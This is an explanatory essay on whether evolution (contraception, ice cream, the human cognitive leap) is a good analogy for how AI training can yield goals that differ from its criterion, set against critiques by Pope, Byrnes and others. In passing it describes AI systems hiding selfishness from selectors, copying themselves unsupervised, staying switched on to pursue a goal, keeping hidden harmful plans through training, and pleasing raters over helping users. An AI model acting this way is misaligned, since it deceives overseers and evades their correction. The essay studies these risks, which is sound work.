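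Words such as "cheating" or "defying evolution" can make contraception sound like a moral failing. But fitness measures reproductive success, not how well people live. If thieves left more surviving children than honest people did, natural selection would favour any heritable tendency to steal. A more neutral description is that people who use contraception often have fewer descendants than they could have had. Some people believe for religious reasons that contraception frustrates a purpose of sex, and the biology neither supports nor refutes that belief.

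Contraception doesn't prove that people have free will, though some draw that conclusion from Dawkins's idea of a rebellion against the genes. A couple who prevent a pregnancy may be acting freely, but their choice isn't evidence of free will just because it lowers their fitness. The maze agent that heads for red objects also does badly by its training criterion, and people wouldn't attribute that to free will. The couple want other things more than another child, and those desires also have causes in their genes, upbringing and culture.

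#### AI as a product of the struggle for survival

The contraception analogy compares natural selection with training only in that both favour whatever scores well. It doesn't require AI systems to reproduce or to fight over anything. Some people take it to mean that AI systems will be ruthless because they evolved by competing to survive, but the analogy doesn't imply this.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and countries will subject AI systems to natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three minimal conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. But dog breeding also meets these conditions. Many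 breeders have favoured meekness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people may be killed or kept from breeding. Boudry and Friederich conclude that selfishness is the expected result only when selection is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent controls which individuals reproduce.

Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that processes can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical Darwinian process, offspring inherit small random changes from one or two parents, and nobody chooses which offspring survive and reproduce. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from rival companies, redesign whole systems at once and have some idea of what a change will do. When Boudry and Friederich wrote, people also decided which systems to build, copy and release. They compare this selection to domestication, but warn that domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe,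 since an army could select systems for how well they kill.

Darwinian reasoning would apply much more directly if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision, the copies varied, and they competed for resources such as computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous. They also consider an AI that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. They argue that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its deception couldn't explain where the selfishness came from.

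The lack of a struggle for survival is not a reason to dismiss every worry about AI, either. Boudry (2025), in a blog post also called *The Selfish Machine*, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that AI systems don't need a survival instinct because they didn't go through natural selection. This is a fair reply to someone who expects an AI to inherit animal instincts, but it doesn't answer Soares's argument that a system with almost any goal can achieve more by staying switched on. Boudry and Friederich set that argument aside as a separate question.

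### Rewriting a typical sentence

A speaker might say, "Evolution wanted us to reproduce, so it gave us a sex drive, but we outsmarted it with contraception." Each part of that sentence can be restated in terms of causes instead of intentions.

| Teleological wording | Causal wording |
|---|---|
| Evolution wanted us to reproduce, | Ancestors who desired sex more tended to leave more surviving children. |
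| so it gave us a sex drive, | The children tended to inherit the desire, so it became common. |
| but we outsmarted it with contraception. | People still have the desire, and contraception lets them satisfy it without having children. |

The original has 18 words and the rewrite has 36. The rewrite also needs a sentence to match the evidence on family size, such as "Many also want children, but fewer than they could raise", which brings the rewrite to 46 words.

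The causal version is also less forceful. The original is easy to repeat because it has two characters, a contest and a winner. The causal version loses the characters and the surprise, and it no longer sounds as if anything went wrong, which is a disadvantage for a speaker who wants to warn people about AI. But the original conveyed a sense of failure only by treating natural selection as a person who had been let down.

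The rewrite explains how the desire spread, which "it gave us a sex drive" leaves out. A listener who knows that the desire spread because of its past effects can work out why it didn't disappear when contraception arrived. "Outsmarted" suggests that people changed, but the story is meant to show that their desire stayed the same.

In a short talk, a speaker can keep most of this by saying, "Natural selection favoured people who liked sex, because liking sex used to lead to children. With contraception it often doesn't, but people still like sex." "Favoured" is also a metaphor, but it has an exact meaning, that people with the trait left more surviving offspring because of it. A speaker can test any other sentence about evolution by asking who left more offspring and why. "Evolution designed us to enjoy fruit" passes, since people who enjoyed fruit ate better and so left more offspring. "Evolution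 wants humanity to reach the stars" is better left out because it can't be restated in these terms.

### When the developers do have intentions

The analogy doesn't require evolution to have intentions. AI developers do have them, but training doesn't use them directly, so inner misalignment can still arise. A developer who hopes for an honest system will get the same system as one who doesn't care, if both use the same data, rewards and settings. Intentions matter when they lead developers to act, for example by choosing a better criterion, testing the system in new situations or training it again. Natural selection has no equivalent of these steps, so the human example can't show how well they would work.

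Talk of what genes are "trying" to do is most helpful where no real agent is doing the selecting. Boudry and Friederich observe that a cocker spaniel's genes could be described as cleverly manipulating breeders into copying them by making puppies cute. This description isn't strictly false, but it is pointless, because the breeders' own preferences already explain traits such as floppy ears. AI developers are also real agents, so it is better to say what they wanted than what "training wanted".

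The developers' intentions also give the AI case a sense of failure that a causal account of human evolution lacks. In the coin experiment, the developers wanted an agent that collected the coin, and they didn't get one. "Wanted" is literally true of the developers, so a speaker can use the word for them and describe human evolution in causal terms.

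## Answering the objection that gradient descent is not natural selection

Zack Davis thinks evolution is worth discussing at length with people who have never considered how AI training could go wrong, but complains that MIRI often compares evolution to AI training without mentioning how they differ. In Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist promises empirical evidence and then brings up human evolution. The optimist, who was hoping for research on gradient descent, makes a face. A speaker can expect the same reaction from anyone who has trained a neural network.

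Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent and natural selection differ. They describe the differences in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on their book's website, and use some of them in their own argument. How much a difference matters depends on what someone concludes from the analogy. A loose similarity between the two processes is enough to support the claim that training can produce the wrong goal, but the claim that developers will struggle to fix the goal requires a much closer similarity.

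### The two updates side by side

Biologists use Lande's equation, named after the biologist Russell Lande, to predict how a population's average traits will change over one generation:

Δz̄ = G β

Δz̄ is the list of changes in the average traits. β, the selection gradient, gives how steeply fitness rises as each trait increases. G is a matrix that describes heritable variation. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* explains that its diagonal entries are the traits' additive genetic variances and its other entries are the covariances between them. The variance measures how much individuals differ in ways their offspring reliably inherit, and the covariance measures how far the genes that raise one trait also raise or lower another.

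The corresponding equation for gradient descent is the rule for a single parameter, applied to all of them at once:

Δθ = −η ∇L

Here θ is the list of parameters, ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss, and η is the learning rate, or step size. The equation has a minus sign because training lowers the loss, whereas selection tends to raise fitness. Both equations multiply a slope by something that determines how far the system moves.

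Suppose a population varies a lot in trait A, with a heritable variance of 0.4, and very little in trait B, with a variance of 0.01. There is no covariance, and fitness has a slope of 0.1 for both traits. Compare this with two network parameters that each have a loss slope of −0.1, and a learning rate of 0.1:

| | Multiplier | Slope towards improvement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
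| Trait B | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Parameter A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Parameter B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The two traits matter equally to fitness, but trait A changes forty times as much because it has more variation for selection to act on. Gradient descent moves both parameters equally. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) describes how populations generally tend to evolve towards combinations of traits that already vary a lot. Biologists call the combination with the most variation the genetic line of least resistance.

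Covariance can even reverse the direction of change. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* separates a trait's direct response to selection from its indirect response, which comes from selection on other traits. If the covariance between A and B is −0.05, trait B gains 0.001 directly and loses 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 indirectly, so it falls by 0.004 overall even though selection favours more of it. In plain gradient descent, each parameter responds only to its own slope, but a network's behaviours can still change together because each parameter usually affects many of them.

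In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) shows that both equations are special cases of one formula. The formula multiplies a force, such as a slope, by a metric, which sets how far each slope moves the system. It can also include momentum and noise. In natural selection, the metric is the matrix of variation. In plain gradient descent, it is a constant. But Adam, a common training algorithm, uses the history of past slopes to scale the step for each parameter separately, so two parameters with the same slope often move by different amounts in real training, as two traits can in natural selection. Strong selection also uses up variation as the better variants take over, and mutation can take a long time to restore it, whereas training doesn't use up its learning rate.

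The shared formula is weaker evidence for the analogy than it may seem. Frank presents it as a way of describing change, not as an empirical hypothesis, and it also covers Newton's method for finding the top of a curve and updating beliefs by Bayes' rule. A formula that fits nearly every learning procedure can't show that two of them will produce similar minds. It does help make the modest point that both processes follow a local slope and that neither equation has a term for what the resulting animal or network wants.

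### Proofs that the two can coincide

Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, has proved that natural selection follows the slope of fitness, on average, under these assumptions:

- A genome is a list of continuous numbers with a fixed length, and each genome has a fixed fitness score.
- Mutations are vanishingly small and equally likely in every direction.
- The fitter of two variants is more likely to win, and its chance of winning depends only on the difference in fitness.
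- The population alternates between one parent and two offspring, an exact copy and a mutant.
- Organisms never combine genes from different sources, as they do in sexual reproduction.

We can see why this works by picturing a genome as a position on a hillside that rises to the north. Mutants appear one step to the north, south, east or west with equal probability. A northern mutant beats the exact copy 60% of the time, a southern one 40% of the time, and the others half the time. Of every 20 mutants that win, on average 6 are to the north, 4 to the south, 5 to the east and 5 to the west. The sideways moves cancel out, leaving an average move of a tenth of a step straight uphill.

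Sourbut also sketches a version with a large population and sexual reproduction. It assumes that every mutation either spreads to the whole population or disappears, and that mutations don't change each other's effects. Sourbut acknowledges that none of the simplifying assumptions is entirely true of real natural selection.

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2021), Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks. Their procedure makes small random changes to all of a network's parameters, then keeps or rejects them according to their effect on the loss. If the changes are small enough, this is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise. They tested it on a network with 90 parameters that was learning to reproduce a wave, keeping only changes that didn't increase the loss. Individual runs strayed from the path of gradient descent,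 but the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. They note that the result doesn't extend to more complex evolutionary methods, such as those that alter a network's structure.

One critic told Sourbut that the assumptions are too idealised for "equivalence" to mean much. In ordinary training, the noise comes from using a small random batch of examples at each step. If two parameters respond to the same feature of the data, an unusual batch will move both at once, whereas in Sourbut's basic model the random parts of their movements are unrelated. The critic also argued that almost any method that tests only nearby points will follow the slope on average, because nothing else there indicates a direction. By that standard, nearly all simple training algorithms are equivalent, yet developers choose carefully between them because they give different results.

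Sourbut replied that the original post had listed these limitations and that real genetics also produces correlated changes. The claim in the post was that natural selection belongs to a broad family of gradient methods. Sourbut also expects direct evidence about trained systems to easily outweigh the analogy on specific questions, such as how a particular kind of network will behave in new situations.

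The critic is right about any argument that depends on the details of how the two processes work, and recent research suggests that such details matter in practice. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained language models by scoring randomly altered copies of a model and moving its parameters towards the alterations that scored well. They report that these models were less likely to exploit flaws in the reward than models trained by reinforcement learning.

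Showing that a system's goals can differ from its training criterion doesn't require a proof that gradient descent and natural selection are equivalent, and Sourbut never thought that conclusion needed mathematical support. In a talk, it is safer to say that both processes gradually change whatever produces behaviour, according to how well the behaviour scores. Calling them mathematically the same invites a long argument about the assumptions.

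### How long selection would need to respond to the pill

Natural selection is extremely slow compared with AI training. Suppose 1% of people carry a gene variant that leads them to have 1% more surviving children than everyone else. There is one carrier for every 99 non-carriers, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. Half the population will have the variant when the ratio has grown 99-fold:

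1.01ⁿ = 99, so *n* = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.01 ≈ 460 generations

At 25 years per generation, this takes about 11,500 years. The calculation treats inheritance as if each child had only one parent, but a more realistic version would usually give a similar timescale.

The contraceptive pill has existed for less than three generations. In three generations, a variant with a 1% reproductive advantage would go from 1% of the population to 1.03%. With a 10% advantage, it would reach about 1.3%. Fertility began to fall before the pill, in Estonia with people born in the 1830s, but even eight generations with a 1% advantage would bring the variant to only 1.08%.

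Traits that depend on many genes can change faster, because selection acts on all of the existing variation at once. Kopp and Matuszewski still think that populations probably can't usually sustain a genetic change of more than 0.1 standard deviations per generation. Three generations at that rate would move a trait's average by 0.3 standard deviations, which would leave most people's desires much as they were.

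Kopp and Matuszewski also review models in which the best value of a trait keeps changing. If it changes steadily, the population's average lags behind it, and faster change makes the lag larger. Some of the mismatch between human desires and modern life may be a lag of this kind, which would shrink if conditions stayed the same for long enough.

For this analogy, human genes have been nearly as fixed since 1960 as the parameters of a finished AI model. The pill is therefore useful for showing how a system behaves when it meets something new after its desires have formed. Selection has barely had time to act, so the pill is a poor example of a failed correction. Developers who find a model misbehaving in a new situation can collect examples and retrain it within weeks. Retraining might fix the underlying goal or only the behaviour they noticed, and the history of the pill isn't evidence for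 either outcome.

The slowness of selection also doesn't explain why people wanted proxies for reproductive fitness in the first place, because selection had millions of years to act on their ancestors' desires.

### Comparing a genome with a language model

The human genome contains about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four kinds and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, the model takes up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the genome.

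Only part of the genome affects how the brain develops. Yudkowsky has guessed that 90% of it is junk and that a tenth of the rest guides the brain's wiring, which would leave 7.5 megabytes. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells, and recording one bit about each would take 12,500 gigabytes. The genome therefore can't specify each connection and has to supply compact instructions for growing a brain, which then acquires most of its detailed content by learning.

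Anything that natural selection builds into a brain has to fit into the genome, a limit people call the information bottleneck. Information also enters the genome slowly, because selection depends on which individuals leave descendants. If one in eight offspring survives to reproduce, for example, that outcome provides three bits of information. By contrast, a training program calculates a separate slope for every parameter each time it processes a batch of text. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a network can learn more from a thousand batches than selection encodes in genes over a thousand generations.

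File sizes can exaggerate the contrast. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman prefers to compare gradient descent with evolution, but mentions the large number of parameters as a possible problem. A reader replied that models have so many parameters mainly because this makes them easier to train and run on parallel hardware, and that the functional part is probably much smaller. The 810 gigabytes are the most the parameters can hold, and the model may have learned much less.

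### Opposite lessons from the bottleneck

Yudkowsky and Soares think people became kind partly because the genome can hold so little information. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and one simple way to look like a good friend is to be one. To be friendly only when it benefited them, they would have needed detailed instructions for deception, which the genome had no room for. They also had to look honest before they were clever enough to work out when they could lie safely.

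Yudkowsky has suggested that the genome might have needed only a small change to produce empathy, because the change could build on an ability people already had. People predict what others will do by imagining themselves in their place. If the change makes them feel some of what they imagine, they will wince when a rock lands on another person's foot, and they will have a reason to help.

A neural network isn't under the same pressure to be economical. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it has room for a huge number of conversational patterns, so it could learn what a friendly person would say in each situation without becoming friendly. They add that predicting what drunk people will say doesn't require getting drunk. They also doubt that training AI systems in simulated tribes would produce human kindness, because evolution has rarely produced it. Lions, for example, routinely kill other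 lions' cubs.

Their guess about what this meant for the models of 2024 has held up less well. Llama 3.1 has 126 layers, each with about four sequential operations, so it performs roughly 500 steps in a row for each piece of text it produces. They suspected that such a model was mostly an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns, though they called this a wild guess. In August 2025, they wrote that newer systems seemed less shallow. The guess is a poor basis for describing current models, which can reason for much longer by writing out intermediate steps.

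#### The case for finer control

Critics are more hopeful about AI training because gradient descent directly changes the parameters that produce behaviour. Natural selection has weak control over a person's goals, since a genome affects behaviour only through a brain that grows and learns.

In *The Standard Analogy*, the optimist adds that developers can give far more detailed feedback. Natural selection depends on which genes get passed on, and a person gets no feedback on which of their thousands of choices helped. Developers can provide the right output for billions of examples. One commenter on the dialogue applies this to people who risk serious injury to impress their friends. Selection might take generations to make such behaviour rarer, but gradient descent would immediately adjust every parameter that contributed to it.

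The optimist's favourite example of success is a network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They examined the network and found that it had learned a real method of addition. The pessimist accepts that training can work this well for arithmetic. But the result concerns particular examples and a particular training method, and it doesn't show that an AI trained to be helpful will want to help.

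#### What direct adjustment cannot do

A very small network shows where fine control runs out. Recall the agent that learned to find its way through mazes where every door was red. Suppose its network gives each object a score and the agent walks to the object with the highest one:

score = *w*₁ × redness + *w*₂ × doorness

A red door has a redness of 1 and a doorness of 1, and its score should be 1. The two inputs are equal for every door in training, so the loss has the same slope for both parameters, and each step changes them equally. If both start at 0, training stops when both reach 0.5. A red door then gets the correct score of 1, but a blue door and a red wall would each get 0.5.

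If *w*₁, the weight on redness, starts at 0.4 and *w*₂, the weight on being a door, starts at 0, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. Red doors still get a perfect score, but a red wall now gets 0.7 and a blue door gets 0.3, so the agent will walk to the wall. The training program calculated an exact slope for each parameter at every step, but those slopes couldn't separate doors from redness because none of the training examples did.

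The developers can fix the problem by adding one more example, a red wall with a correct score of 0. The only values that give no loss are then *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1, and gradient descent will find them. The critics are right that direct adjustment is powerful once the training examples contain the difference that matters. But as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, it can't supply that difference if the developers haven't thought of it or can't safely create an example of it.

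The same reasoning applies to an AI with a hidden plan to harm people. Some optimists expect gradient descent to remove the plan because the network could use the parameters that encode it for something more useful. Others reply that a large network has plenty of spare capacity, and that the same parameters might also help it predict the plots of murder mysteries. If the plan doesn't affect the network's outputs in training, gradient descent gets no signal to remove it.

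#### Weighing the two lessons

Both sides also appeal to simplicity. The optimist in Davis's dialogue thinks training tends to find simple functions, and that the simplest function that predicts text is probably just a text predictor, with no other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent has some tendency towards simple solutions, but they think natural selection had a much stronger one. Comparing the genome's megabytes with a model's gigabytes can't settle this, because many different goals would fit within either limit, and the limit doesn't determine which of them will form.

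The bottleneck argument also creates a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares. If natural selection and gradient descent differ so much that human kindness gives us little reason for hope about AI, a critic can say that human contraception gives us correspondingly little reason for fear. Their best answer is that the lesson of contraception requires only that both processes blindly adjust a system's inner parts to get a certain outward behaviour, while the hope that AI will be kind requires training to find the same solution that selection found. This answer defends the claim that training can produce the wrong goal, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

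### Whether training has a concept to work with

Some critics think the decisive difference is that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so they had no desire for it that selection could strengthen.

A language model, by contrast, has processed an enormous number of descriptions of kindness, suffering and good advice, and it has to represent these things in some form to predict text about them. If it already represents human welfare, training might only need to give that representation more influence over what the model does.

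One person who doubted this explanation pointed out that our ancestors understood what grandchildren were, yet people didn't evolve to want as many surviving grandchildren as possible above all else. Someone with that desire would probably have had more surviving grandchildren than someone with the usual mixture of desires. The doubter liked the idea of two grandchildren but found the idea of a hundred less appealing, partly because of a fondness for peace and quiet.

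The doubter offered several possible reasons. Planning for grandchildren may have taken too much thought or more intelligence than early humans had. Selection may have had to build on existing desires, or the genome may have had no easy way to strengthen this desire. AI training could face similar obstacles. The critic replied that having a concept was never supposed to be enough on its own, since acting on it also had to lead to more descendants. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the missing concept was only one of several obstacles.

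#### Understanding a value and holding it

Soares replies more directly in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, arguing that an AI's convincing answers to moral questions mostly show that it can predict what people would say or want to hear, and reveal little about what it pursues. Similarly, biologists understand inclusive fitness better than anyone, but they don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible.

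This shows that a system can understand a value without holding it, but training may still be able to connect the two. Biologists learn about inclusive fitness after their desires have largely formed, and nobody then adjusts their brains to make them care about it. A language model learns its concepts in pretraining, and its developers then further adjust its parameters by rewarding certain answers. If the model gives better answers when its representation of human welfare guides them, gradient descent can strengthen that representation's influence on its answers.

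The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* gives a reason to expect training to work as intended. Much of a language model's ability comes from imitating human text, and developers often penalise the model during reinforcement learning if its answers differ too much from those it would have given before that stage. Training therefore steers an existing system rather than searching through every possible way to earn reward. The pessimist replies that the results look good because developers trained the system to look good to them.

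Either side could be right, because a language model has concepts of both human welfare and what people tend to approve of. In most training examples, the answer that helps the user is also the one a rater prefers, just as every door in the maze is red. The small network had separate inputs for redness and doorness from the start, and it still relied on the wrong one. Having a concept of human welfare makes the intended goal possible, but developers still need examples in which helping people and pleasing raters lead to different answers. They also need to reward the right answer in those examples, which can be hard if the raters can't tell which answer is better.

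The objection about concepts therefore deserves more weight than the others. It gives a specific reason why training might succeed where natural selection couldn't have. Researchers have to test trained models to find out how often training does succeed.

### Which differences matter for which claim

We can use the maze example to sort these differences by asking whether each one would help training produce an agent that seeks doors when every door in the examples is red.

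Speed would not help, because a program that took a million steps a second would reach the same values of *w*₁ and *w*₂, only sooner. Calculating a slope for every parameter doesn't help either. Speed and slopes do make it much easier to correct the agent once somebody has noticed the problem and found a red wall to train on. Detailed feedback does help, because a larger and more varied set of examples is more likely to include a red wall from the start.

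| Difference from natural selection | Does it affect whether the goal matches the criterion? | Does it affect how hard a mismatch is to correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't depend on heritable variation | Only by changing which proxies are easy to reach | Yes, developers don't have to wait for new variation |
| Training is much faster | No | Yes, developers can retrain a model in weeks |
| Training adjusts every parameter directly | Not if the examples fit several goals | Yes, once the examples separate those goals |
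| A model can store much more than a genome | Yes, but people disagree about the direction | Unclear |
| Developers can give detailed feedback | Yes, it rules out more of the wrong goals | Yes |
| A model can represent the intended goal | Yes, it makes that goal easier to learn | Yes, if training can strengthen its influence |

None of the differences in the middle column guarantees that a system's goals will match its training criterion. A mismatch remains possible as long as the training examples are consistent with more than one goal. The differences do affect how likely training is to produce the wrong goal, so they matter to anyone who uses the human case to forecast the results of AI training.

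A speaker can therefore concede much of the objection that gradient descent isn't natural selection. They could reply, "You're right, and developers can correct mistakes far faster than evolution can. But they can only correct the ones they find, and a system can get every training example right for the wrong reason." A speaker who has claimed that such mistakes will be too hard to find or fix also needs evidence from AI systems.

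## Choosing the comparison: evolution, lifetime learning or animal breeding

When developers notice an unwanted behavior in a model, they can train it out of that same model. Natural selection can't do this to a person, because it changes only the next generation's genes, and each brain then learns for itself. Two AI safety researchers, Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope, argue that the usual analogy conflates evolution with learning within a lifetime. If they are right, a training run corresponds to one person's upbringing, not to the evolution of a species.

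### Who plays the part of evolution

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes describes a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, repeatedly edits an inner one, which picks moves based on what is on the screen. Natural selection is similarly an outer algorithm, with the brain as the inner one. Byrnes argues against expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, to arrive in the same way. In that scenario, engineers would start an automatic search, and the search, rather than the engineers, would design the intelligence.

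Byrnes finds this unlikely because of how engineers work. People who wanted to build a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics rather than putting random machines through many generations of selection. Automatic search is good at producing programs that need little computation to run but are too complicated for anyone to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks but depend on a few simple principles, and people invented all the well-known algorithms. So Byrnes expects engineers to write the AI's learning algorithm, whereas natural selection produced the human one.

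This changes the table of correspondences:

| Human case | Counterpart in the usual analogy | Counterpart for Byrnes and Pope |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Engineers improving their code |
| Genome | Parameters | The code that trains and runs the model |
| Inborn reward circuits | None | The reward function |
| Learning over a lifetime | None | Training |
| Connections between brain cells | None | Parameters |
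| An adult's thoughts and actions | The trained model's behaviour | The trained model's behaviour |

The post *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* similarly compares evolution to the whole field of machine learning research.

Byrnes mentions one exception. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, could in a sense learn from the text in its prompt while its parameters stayed fixed, so gradient descent had produced something like a learner. Byrnes set this aside because he didn't think that kind of learning would be enough for AGI. Models with fixed parameters have since become far better at working through unfamiliar problems, so the exception matters more now. To the extent that a model learns this way, pretraining partly plays evolution's role. But developers still adjust the parameters directly, which fits the new table better than the old one.

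Byrnes expects "very difficult inner alignment problems" whichever way AGI arrives and has no idea which way would be easier to make safe, so he doesn't mean the new table to be reassuring.

### What becomes of contraception and ice cream

Pope thinks that, because of the two levels, the human case doesn't fit the usual account of distribution shift, in which the same system meets both the old conditions and the new ones. A forager and a modern office worker are different people whose brains learned from different experiences, so in machine learning terms they are two training runs. Pope expects two learners with different training data to behave more differently than one learner in two settings, so the human case would make AI look less predictable than it is.

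This is a good objection to treating "humans" as one system that evolution trained and then released into the modern world. It is weaker when applied to the history of the pill. Many women who were about thirty in 1960 started using the pill after forming their desires without it. Each was an individual learner who encountered a new option, although she also kept learning afterwards.

The inborn rewards did come before the modern world. Sweet tastes were pleasant long before anyone made ice cream, and children today are born with much the same reward circuits as foragers' children. The closest AI equivalent would be a reward function that developers wrote for one set of tasks and then reused to train a new model on other tasks. If that went badly, the fault would be in the reward function, so the failure would be outer misalignment. Under the new table, ice cream is therefore not an example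 of inner misalignment.

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a response to a podcast interview, Pope argues that human values form by principles not very different from those of current AI training. On this account, someone tastes ice cream, their inborn circuits respond to the sugar and fat, and they become more inclined to seek it out. Our ancestors never encountered ice cream, so selection could not remove the reward for eating it. AI developers, however, can watch what a model does and withhold the reward, and Pope's lesson is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions".

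Pope admits this isn't easy. Developers often use a second trained network to calculate rewards, and they don't know exactly what it will favour. One critic asked what in the system would recognise that an action was bad and overrule the reward. Somebody has to notice the problem first, just as the maze agent's developers had to think of showing it a red wall. Pope is right that developers have an advantage over natural selection, but it applies only to behaviour they can see and judge correctly.

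### Culture and the human leap

The two levels also matter for the sharp left turn. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the sudden growth of human abilities like this:

1. An animal learns throughout its life, and natural selection can't step in to correct what it learns.
2. When the animal dies, its learning dies with it. The next generation inherits only genes, and these have hardly changed.
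3. Human culture got around this limit by passing some of each generation's learning on to the next.
4. Learning is far faster than natural selection, so once it could accumulate, human abilities shot up.

Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. A brain would then make about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning is passed on through culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

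To get a leap for the same reason, AI developers would have to create an inner learner whose training signal had nothing to do with human aims, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Pope thinks this would be so wasteful that nobody would do it, even if they cared only about making AI more capable. One experimental method used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop than on its outer one, and later researchers got about the same results with almost no inner loop.

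Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers have nothing to learn from the explosions because they don't use landmines. Similarly, if we know what caused the leap in human abilities, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress.

Pope still thinks AI progress could speed up abruptly, either because AI systems do AI research or because they seek out their own training data. He expects the change to be less abrupt than the human one and expects current alignment methods to mostly keep working. He lists eight such methods and eleven technical advances, and doubts that combining any of the methods with any of the advances would be catastrophic. He suggests that researchers test randomly chosen pairs. He is more worried about AI systems that refine their own training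 data, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its design.

#### Kulveit: nobody knows what caused the leap

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that Pope's second step is speculative or wrong. Animals pass on more than genes, since parents teach, the young imitate them, and beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when a monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another monkey make it. Kulveit takes these mirror neurons to be equipment for copying behaviour on a large scale. If animals could gain so easily by passing on what they had learned, he finds it suspicious that those with the means to do so did not.

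Kulveit proposes instead that culture started a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and compete. This led to the discovery of things like fire, symbolic language and trade. To show how that could cause a leap, Kulveit imagines a world where repeating a certain string of 128 bits lets people cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50%. Their ancestors could have been easily able to pass on 128 bits without ever finding the right ones. We don't know whether human history was more like this or more like Pope's account, so Kulveit thinks we can't use it to rule out a leap in AI. But he shares Pope's scepticism about drawing strong conclusions from evolution.

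One commenter answered that animals' methods are far weaker than speech. Leaving a dam behind isn't teaching, and imitation shows how to do something but not why it works. Pope's argument would still hold if it said instead that other animals' learning doesn't improve from one generation to the next. This change keeps most of Pope's second step intact, but it doesn't explain what allowed human learning to start improving, which is the gap Kulveit found.

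#### Mowshowitz: the history still counts as evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, objected to the claim that evolution provides *no* evidence. He argued that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their fitness, it would be crazy not to find this reassuring about AI. So the history we actually have must be at least slightly worrying.

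Mowshowitz also argued that Pope's conditions for a repeat of the human leap are too strict. In his view, an inner learner could cause trouble even if nobody created it deliberately and it lacked a billionfold advantage. He also argued that AI systems that do AI research or choose their own training data would resemble people improving what they teach their children, which Pope holds responsible for the leap.

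A calculation with invented numbers shows how far apart Pope and Mowshowitz are on the value of the evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that sudden leaps are a general feature of growing intelligence. They think a human leap had a 60% chance of happening if so and a 20% chance if not. Learning that the leap happened should raise their estimate from 10% to 25%. Now suppose they are also 80% sure of Pope's explanation, which would have produced the leap in either case. The chance of a human leap is then 92% if sudden leaps are a general feature and 84% if not, so their estimate rises only to about 11%. If they are 50% sure of the explanation, it rises to about 13%. The human leap is some evidence, as Mowshowitz says, but weak evidence for anyone who finds Pope's account fairly convincing.

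### Lifetime learning as the comparison

If training is like a lifetime of learning, the question is whether people want the reward that shapes their brains. Mostly they don't pursue it for its own sake. Plenty of people believe heroin would feel wonderful but refuse to try it. A reward strengthens whatever the brain was doing just before it arrived, so someone who has never taken heroin hasn't developed a habit of seeking it. Their other desires, such as keeping their job and looking after their children, give them reasons to avoid the drug. Addiction shows that people can come to pursue a reward at the expense of almost everything else, but usually only after they have experienced it.

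Pope gives a similar example about prediction. Brains constantly learn to predict what they will see next, yet people don't sit in dark rooms so that their predictions will always be right.

Alex Turner made the corresponding claim about AI in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". Reinforcement learning uses reward to change a model, and this doesn't generally create a model that wants reward. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 response to *AGI Ruin*, he writes that training an AI to maximise a reward doesn't generally make it "internally 'motivated' to maximize reward".

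An explainer can therefore use lifetime learning alone to support the first conclusion, that a system can come to want something other than what its training scored. Lifetime learning also works more like AI training than evolution does. A listener who objects that gradient descent isn't natural selection may accept that their own brain learns from rewards they don't try to maximise.

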